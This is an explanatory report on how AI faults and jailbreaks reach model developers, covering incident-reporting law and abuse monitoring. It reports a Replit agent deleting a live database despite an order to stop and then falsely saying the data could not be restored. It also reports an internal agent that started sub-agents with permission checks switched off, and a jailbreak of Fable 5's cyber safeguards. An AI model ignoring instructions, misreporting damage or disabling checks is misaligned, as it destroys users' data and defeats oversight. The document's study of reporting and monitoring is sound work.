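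People who use a model through another company's product have a harder time reporting problems to the model's developer. In 2024 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed six developers' policies in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards*. The report gives the example of My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Users could report a bad answer to Snapchat from within the app, but to reach OpenAI they had to find a form on OpenAI's website. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft required companies that built on their models to pass on the reports they received. The Center also points out that a company whose product breaks the developer's rules has no incentive to forward a complaint that proves it. These findings are two years old, and contracts may have changed since.

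### Going public

Some customers skip all of these channels and report problems publicly. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, which proved false when he tried. Lemkin described this in a series of posts on X.

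Replit learned of the deletion from a post on X, according to its chief executive, Amjad Masad, who replied there within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a project but not change it.

It is less clear whether the model's developer found out. Replit had built its agent largely on Anthropic's Claude models, but Masad's statement mentions neither Anthropic nor any fault in a model. His remedies were sensible because they keep the agent from reaching a live database and deleting it. But they don't address an agent ignoring an instruction to stop and then giving false information about the damage, which could recur in any other product that uses the same model. The developer would have needed Lemkin's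 session to investigate that behaviour, and Replit held the session.

### Reproducing the fault

A developer may be unable to find the cause of a problem even with many reports of it. In August 2025 users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

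- From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally made Claude insert odd characters, for instance Thai ones in an English answer.
- A change made at about the same time exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The model sometimes discarded the likeliest next word as a result.

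The first reports looked like ordinary complaints, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and kept coming. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

Privacy controls made the bugs harder to find. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore had descriptions of bad answers but often couldn't see the exchanges they needed to reproduce them. Anthropic blames its own tests at least as much, and it eventually fixed all three bugs. Its promised remedies included better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and it asked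 users to keep submitting bad answers through the apps.

Specialised deployers find it harder to give the developer the original text behind a problem report. When someone at a law firm presses the thumbs-down button, privileged text may go to the developer with the complaint. If the firm forbids that, it can send a description or try to reproduce the fault with an invented document. A fault that appears in fewer than one request in a hundred may not appear with the invented document. If the firm has zero data retention, the developer probably has no copy of the original to examine, even with the firm's permission.

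### Amazon's report on Fable 5

A report from Amazon about a safeguard prompted the largest documented response so far. Amazon is not a typical deployer, because it sells access to Claude through its cloud, takes part in Project Glasswing and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted partners could use, but it has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Within days, Amazon researchers testing Fable found a way of prompting it that got past those safeguards. The model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

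#### How the finding reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on two sources familiar with Amazon. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled for an unrelated reason. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

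According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Politico's source gave a different account, saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, the warning was less accidental. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments commonly ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

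Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios does not name them, and it is unclear whether they had their own findings or were repeating Amazon's. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

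#### The suspension

The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unexplained national security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Insider.gr's *Amazon*, which also draws on Reuters.

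That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic needed permission before it let any foreign national use the two models, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Fortune (2026) also relays a claim from Semafor, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

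The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had just adopted the model had lost access to it for almost three weeks because of a report that few of them could have known about.

#### When Anthropic first knew

Anthropic's account of 30 June begins with the government learning of Amazon's report and does not include the date Anthropic itself heard of the finding. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but they do not give the date, the recipient or the channel.

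The other sources suggest a window of about three days for the report to reach Anthropic. Amazon's researchers were testing a newly released model, so they are very unlikely to have reported anything before 9 June. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. If that is right, Anthropic had at least some time to judge the report before the order came, but the source may have meant only the conversations on Friday.

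Anthropic could have known about the jailbreak for days and still have been surprised to learn that the government considered it a threat to national security. Both sides' complaints would then be partly true. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the ordinary reporting route from a partner to the developer failed or had no time to work.

#### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. On 12 June it said the technique had turned up a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It did not mention the code that demonstrated an exploit until its 30 June account, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

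By then Anthropic had also compared models and found that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the demonstration, it lists eight models that could produce the same code as Fable 5, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5. It concluded that the technique had not unlocked anything that only a Mythos-class model can do.

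Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling on the administration to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

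This comparison is decent evidence that the demonstrated harm was small, but weaker evidence about how far the same technique could have gone. It is based on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the technique might have produced on harder targets, where Fable's advantage over older models would matter more. Amazon's report is not public, so outsiders can't check whether its researchers tried harder targets.

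#### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic changed the safeguard anyway. It worked with the government to train a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material. It calls this a safety margin, and believes Amazon's technique reached only material within it. The new classifier in effect makes blocking stricter in part of the margin, so it stops more legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

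Much of that burden falls on specialised deployers. A bank's security team that asks Fable to look for weaknesses in the bank's own code is doing work that resembles an attack. Even before the suspension, many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. Anthropic says it will refine the classifier to reduce false alarms. To do that, it will need reports from the people whose work the classifier has blocked.

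The episode also changed how Anthropic takes in reports. The company opened a HackerOne programme for possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, so officials should hear about a future finding from Anthropic as well as from whoever made it.

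### Scoring a jailbreak

Amazon, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe the finding was. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners are drafting a scale with four criteria to provide one. Two criteria cover what a jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two cover how soon it could cause real-world harm.

In a hypothetical report, a security analyst at a bank finds that framing a request a certain way gets a model, on the second try, to write a working attack on one outdated type of server. A free tool already does the same thing, and she has told nobody outside the bank.

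| Criterion | Low score | High score | The analyst's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts | Low, because a free tool exists |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack | Low, because it affects one type of server |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | High |
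| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online | Low, while she keeps it private |

This looks like a minor jailbreak, which a developer could reasonably fix in the normal course of work. If a colleague posted the technique online, its discoverability would become high within a day, without any change to the model. If the technique also worked on current servers that no existing tool can attack, the first two scores would rise too, and the report would become urgent. The June draft assigns no numbers and has no rule for combining the four scores, so two companies could still rank the same report differently.

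The first criterion also supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Officials were not persuaded by the argument that other models could do the same thing, but under the scale, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain for that reason. The scale has some credibility beyond Anthropic because Amazon is helping to write it. A government still might not accept a low score as a reason to leave a model online.

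The scale doesn't cover the doctor's wrong dose, because no attack is involved. The closest thing to a published rule for such faults is a passage in Anthropic's risk report about how staff respond to strange behaviour in its models. They are more likely to assign a full team to a major problem, and less likely to investigate failures that are rarer and have "no clear path to catastrophe". That is a reasonable way to allocate engineers' time when the concern is catastrophic risk, as it is in that report. But by those criteria, staff would be less likely to investigate an allergy missing from one note in several thousand, because the failure is rare and harms one patient at a time, even though it could kill that patient.

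## Legal duties to report incidents back to developers

When an AI tool leaves an allergy out of a patient's note, the hospital can tell the model's developer, but the law usually doesn't require it to. Since 2024, European and American lawmakers have created several duties to report AI incidents. Most of these reports go to a government agency, and none of the AI laws discussed here requires a software vendor to tell the company that trained the model.

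### Who has to tell whom

"Incident reporting" can mean a deployer reporting to the provider of the tool, the provider reporting to a public authority, or the model's developer reporting to a public authority. A law that requires one of these doesn't necessarily require the others.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers to report incidents to the provider, and Article 73 requires the provider to report them to a national authority. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to report to government. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) states that China's 2023 rules require companies offering generative AI to give users a channel for reporting problems. These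 companies must also report illegal content to the government.

Under the AI Act, a "provider" puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so the provider of a note-writing tool is normally its vendor. The developer of the "general-purpose AI model" inside the tool is the provider of that model and has separate duties. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, so the hospital is a deployer, but a vendor doesn't become one just by building on a model.

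### High-risk systems in the EU

Articles 26, 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment or law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs for as long as the system is in use. Some of this data can come from deployers. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider, though police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. This duty is the most likely to cover an ordinary error that a doctor catches in time, because it applies even if no one has been harmed.

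The duties to report a serious incident have a higher threshold. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm. One of its examples of indirect harm is a wrong diagnosis by a doctor who relied on a faulty image analysis.

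The draft guidance also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. A vendor could use that exception to argue that the doctor should have spotted the missing allergy before signing the note. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that an output that contributes to harm through a human decision can still trigger the duty, provided someone used the system as intended or in a foreseeable way. It is surely foreseeable that a doctor will overlook an omission in a draft.

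A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report to the authority as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days if someone died and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement that affects people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

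The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The draft guidance treats software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations, so a vendor that wants to test a different model may have to notify the authorities first.

#### How quickly is "immediately"?

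Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours for deployers. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September. The accompanying notice, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November, and no final version seems to have followed. The 24-hour limit is still only the Commission's proposed interpretation of the legal deadline, which is "immediately".

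#### When the duties start

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III. They apply to medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028.

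Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they may have kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows. This probably makes little practical difference, because the EU postponed the article that defines high-risk systems, and the reporting duty covers no systems until that article applies.

Systems placed on the market before the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although separate provisions apply to systems intended for public authorities.

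### What Europe asks of developers

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that their failures could do widespread damage. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

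The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and developers can prove compliance in other ways. OpenAI signed in 2025.

#### Monitoring and reporting channels

The Code calls for developers to monitor their models' capabilities, behaviour and effects after release. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists methods such as collecting users' feedback, running dedicated reporting channels and bug bounties, and logging use while protecting privacy. Developers can also watch social media and software repositories for signs of problems.

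Under the Code, developers should consider telling vendors and other downstream firms about any direct reporting channels, to help identify serious incidents. That could help a vendor that doesn't know whom to contact. But the Code applies only to developers, so the vendor can still decide not to report.

#### Deadlines, causes and near misses

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a set of deadlines that appears to come from the Code, since Article 73 has no five-day limit:

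- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The developer then updates the authorities every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, the time limits start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that nobody tells about an incident can go months without missing a deadline.

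Under the Code, the developer should also provide a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard that failed. For a note-writing tool, the inputs are the transcript of a patient's consultation. Under zero data retention, the developer would have to ask the vendor or the hospital for the transcript, and both may be barred from sharing it.

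Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act never mentions them, while the Code treats them as evidence for identifying risks. They can also be a reason to review the developer's safety framework or update its report on a model. A doctor who notices that an allergy has been left out has had a near miss in the everyday sense, but the developer might not count it because this part of the Code covers risks on a much larger scale.

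### A missed allergy in a European hospital

EU law doesn't bind the London hospitals described earlier, so suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a similar tool in late 2028, when the postponed rules apply. The tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a draft note, and the doctor signs it. The next day a colleague prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends a week in intensive care.

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital's duty to report incidents involving an AI note-writing tool depends on whether the tool is high-risk, and it may well not be. Annex III covers some medical uses, such as triage of emergency patients, but not ordinary note-writing. The tool would normally be high-risk only if it were a medical device that an outside body had to assess before sale. If the tool isn't high-risk, Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to report incidents to anyone.

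If the tool is high-risk, the hospital must tell the vendor immediately. The vendor then reports the injury under medical device law, because for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. EU device law normally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority, or 10 if a patient died or deteriorated unexpectedly.

The legal duty to pass the information along ends with the vendor, which does not have to tell the model's developer. The vendor must investigate and fix its own product, so it has a practical reason to contact the developer if it suspects the model. It could also add an automatic allergy check, rewrite its instructions to the model or switch to another one. Each of these changes might protect the hospital's patients while leaving other vendors that use the same model unaware of the problem.

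The developer might still learn of an incident from the authorities. Under Article 73, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, and the AI Office can demand information from developers. But the injury in Lyon would be reported under the device rules instead. Banks have a similar exception where financial law already requires an equivalent report. The Commission is more likely to hear of a credit-scoring system that rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, because a large-scale breach of fundamental rights remains reportable under Article 73.

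If the developer sells a high-risk system under its own name, it is the provider, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital using the system to report incidents directly to the developer. If the hospital instead builds a high-risk tool on the developer's API, the hospital is both provider and deployer, so it must report incidents to the authority but has no duty to tell the developer.

#### Whether contracts fill the gap

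A contract could require the vendor to report model faults to the developer within a day or two. The AI Act already requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. But this agreement covers the information and help that the vendor, as provider, needs from the developer, as supplier, so information flows mainly from the developer to the vendor. The Code likewise asks developers to send documentation to downstream firms within 14 days of a request.

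There is little public evidence that contracts require deployers to report incidents to developers. The Center for American Progress found no such requirement at OpenAI or Microsoft in 2024, and the contracts that large vendors negotiate are private.

EU lawmakers have created the missing duty for security vulnerabilities. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds one in a component of its product must tell whoever makes or maintains the component. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, the Act's main product requirements apply from December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities since September 2026. The duty to tell suppliers wouldn't cover an omitted allergy, and it may not cover a model that runs on somebody else's servers, but it is a precedent for making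 vendors report faults to their suppliers.

### American state laws and medical devices

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

A critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also includes tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. One patient's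 allergic reaction to a prescribed drug would almost certainly not qualify.

Some much more dramatic events may also fall outside these reporting duties. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents. In August OpenAI called for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would widen what developers must look for inside their own laboratories, but it wouldn't bring them more information from hospitals or banks.

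New York's RAISE Act builds on California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that deals with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

American medical device rules are older and require more of a product's users. Hospitals must tell the manufacturer when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths. Doctors' offices are exempt. The manufacturer must also report to the FDA.

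| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident, on a framework similar to California's | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
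| US device rules for hospitals | Death or serious injury that a device may have caused | 10 working days | Manufacturer; also the FDA for a death |
| US device rules for manufacturers | The same, or a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days in some urgent cases | FDA |

Many note-writing tools probably aren't devices under American law. If the FDA did regulate one as a device, an American hospital would have to report the intensive care case to the vendor. As in Lyon, the duty to report would not extend beyond the vendor, because the vendor is responsible for the finished device and so counts as its manufacturer.

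### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that any such system involves. The table applies them to three of the regimes above.

| Design choice | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California, SB 53 | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning and accountability | Mainly accountability | Learning and accountability |
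| Who sends and receives reports | Deployers to providers; both to authorities | Developers to the state; the public may also report | Hospitals to manufacturers; both to the FDA |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Safety and security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Actual harm | Mostly actual harm, plus some dangerous deception | Actual harm and some malfunctions |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory for developers | Mandatory for hospitals and manufacturers |
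| Who knows the reporter's identity | The recipients, in confidence | The state, in confidence | The FDA, which generally withholds the hospital's name from the public |
| What happens afterwards | Investigation, correction and action by the authority | State review and an anonymised annual summary | Investigation, possible recalls and a public database |

A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. To learn from mistakes, a system needs people to report early and candidly, and they are less likely to do that if the recipient can fine them. Wei and Heim say this is why systems rarely pursue learning and accountability together, and suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each. The Commission's draft guidance nevertheless gives Article 73 both goals, so a vendor would send its early warning to an authority that can act against the vendor.

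Who reports matters most for specialised deployers, because each party knows a different part of what happened. The Lyon hospital knows that the patient was harmed. The vendor knows its instructions to the model and may have the draft, while the developer can check whether the fault occurs in other products. SB 53 requires only developers to report, which is reasonable for a stolen model but of little help with an error that only ward staff can see.

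Wei and Heim use aviation to show what extra reporters can add. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply another 7% of all reports and add information to a further 7% that someone else also reported.

The American device rules are the only ones in the table that clearly require reports of malfunctions before anyone is hurt. A manufacturer that learns of a malfunction must report it if a recurrence could probably kill or seriously injure someone. A comparable rule for developers would cover a model that repeatedly leaves allergies out of notes, even if doctors had caught every omission so far.

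### Reporting and information sharing

Companies can also exchange safety information without filing a legal report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) tries to keep such exchanges separate from legal reporting. The Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

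The Forum defines incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually required by law, with information flowing mostly one way. It describes information sharing as continuous and generally voluntary, with every participant able to give and receive information. The Forum thinks sharing is better suited to near misses and other early warnings, because a broad reporting duty would overwhelm authorities with minor cases. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties.

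Those arguments are plausible, although the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. The Forum objects to deadlines set as if a company already knew an incident's root cause. The Code of Practice partly addresses that objection by letting developers report in stages.

Members of the Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe any.

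An omitted allergy doesn't fit this scheme well, and hospitals and their vendors aren't part of it. If a vendor told a developer about the omission, the agreement would give the developer little reason to warn competing developers, even if their models made the same mistake.

### What the authorities have published

The best-known filing under the European rules came from OpenAI. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but it wouldn't say when the report had arrived.

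The Commission has not published the report or said which provision OpenAI filed it under. Hennis doubts that the event was a serious incident in the legal sense, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. He suggests that developers may report doubtful cases more readily because the Code states that doing so "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI was reporting on its own agents and did not need a customer to tell it what had happened.

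On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office also sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in November that it had since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If the Commission ever publishes the answers, they could show whether developers hear anything from specialised deployers.

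No incident report filed by a hospital, bank or other specialised deployer under the AI Act or the state laws appears to be public. Neither the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems nor New York's law has taken practical effect yet. California must produce annual summaries from January 2027, but they will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

The FDA publishes individual device reports in a searchable database. If a note-writing tool counted as a device, a report there would identify the vendor's product. Other hospitals and the model's developer could find the report, but it might not show which model the product was using.

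## Automated monitoring of business traffic

Developers can also look for problems themselves, without waiting for a customer or regulator to report them. Anthropic applies its usage policy, real-time safety classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, including traffic from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). However, Anthropic designed this monitoring to find abuse, not errors such as a wrong dose in a hospital's draft note.

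### From one request to a warning

If someone using a bank's account asks Claude Fable 5 to find weaknesses in a payment system, safety classifiers score the request. According to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, these classifiers are separate AI systems that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If a classifier flags the request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Fable's system card, the safety document released with the model, also describes safeguards against work on frontier language models, which the announcement did not mention.

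This check runs as the request comes in, so it works even if nobody stores the text. It should catch an explicit request for ransomware. It is much less useful for the question about the payment system, because the bank's security engineer and a thief with a stolen API key (the code that identifies a customer's software to the developer) might word it identically.

To tell legitimate use from misuse, the developer has to look at the account's other activity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is routine in security work, but together they could be preparation for a break-in. Anthropic's *Data retention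 practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through.

Linking requests is also the most likely way to notice a stolen key. If a retailer has used its key for months to write product descriptions, and the key is suddenly used to scan other companies' servers, someone else probably has it.

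Agents that exceed their authority are a similar problem. A command to delete a database looks ordinary unless the reviewer also sees an earlier instruction to leave the database alone. Anthropic monitors its own staff's agents for severe violations of the user's intent and for attempts to avoid observation, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a review of the risk report Anthropic published in August. Anthropic's explanation of why it retains customers' data mentions only misuse, so it is unclear whether it also checks that data for agents that exceed their authority.

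An incident inside Anthropic shows why monitoring records matter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, recounts how an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the incident only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

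When automated systems flag a customer's text, a person may read it. Anthropic allows only a small set of approved reviewers to do so, and logs each access in a form they can't alter. A reviewer can follow a long exchange and see whether the questions together form an attack, but can't tell from the text alone whether the customer, such as a bank, had ordered a security test.

The bank can answer that question, so the last step, in which the developer warns the customer, restricts the account or bans it, can also produce feedback. If the bank replies that its own staff were running a test, the developer learns that the alarm was false. If the key was stolen, the bank can replace it. A developer that banned the account without asking would cut off a paying customer and might never find out what had happened.

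The table sets out the most that each step could reveal.

| Step | Deliberate misuse | Stolen key | Agent exceeding its authority | Wrong expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one request | Openly harmful requests | Only if the thief asks for something openly harmful | Little, without the earlier instructions | Nothing |
| Linking requests | An attack split into innocent-looking parts | A sudden change in the kind of work | An action that contradicts an earlier instruction | Nothing |
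| Human review | Whether the parts fit together | Whether the change looks suspicious in context | Whether the instruction really ruled out the action | An error, if the text was flagged for another reason and the reviewer knows the field |
| Contact with the customer | Who sent the requests | Whether the key was stolen | What the customer had authorised | Nothing, unless somebody asks |

### How weak evidence adds up

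A small calculation shows why developers want to link requests. Suppose attackers control one account in 100,000, and each monitored request is only 1.1 times as likely under an attacker's control as under normal use. That is very weak evidence, such as a slightly odd question about remote access might provide.

The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99,999. By Bayes' rule, each independent request multiplies them by 1.1, so after *n* requests they are 1.1ⁿ to 99,999.

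| Requests considered together | Chance that the account is under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 39,000 |
| 50 | about 1 in 850 |
| 100 | about 12% |
| 150 | about 94% |

A single request barely changes the chance that an account is misusing the model, so it doesn't justify action. A hundred requests raise that chance to about 12%, which easily justifies a closer look but not a ban, because about 88 of every 100 accounts that reached this level would be innocent.

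These figures are too optimistic because real requests are not independent. A security engineer on a two-week project may send a hundred questions that all look slightly suspicious for the same reason. If the last 99 add no information to the first, the chance stays at about 1 in 91,000. A system that treated all 100 as independent evidence would wrongly flag her legitimate work as an attack. Dependence can also increase suspicion, as in Houze's example, where two questions together are more suspicious than either would suggest alone.

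Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention (ZDR), and those are enough for multiplying scores. But a score records only what the classifier detected in a request when it arrived. A developer must also store the text to detect that two seemingly harmless questions could be harmful together, or to search last week's traffic for a jailbreak discovered today.

None of this helps detect the missing penicillin allergy. A faulty note is no more likely to come from an attacker than from an honest doctor, so the multiplier is 1, and applying it a hundred times changes nothing. Finding the omission would take a separate check that compares the draft with the transcript and looks for medical mistakes. Even that would miss an allergy that nobody mentioned in the consultation because it was already in the hospital's files.

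### The dispute over 30-day retention

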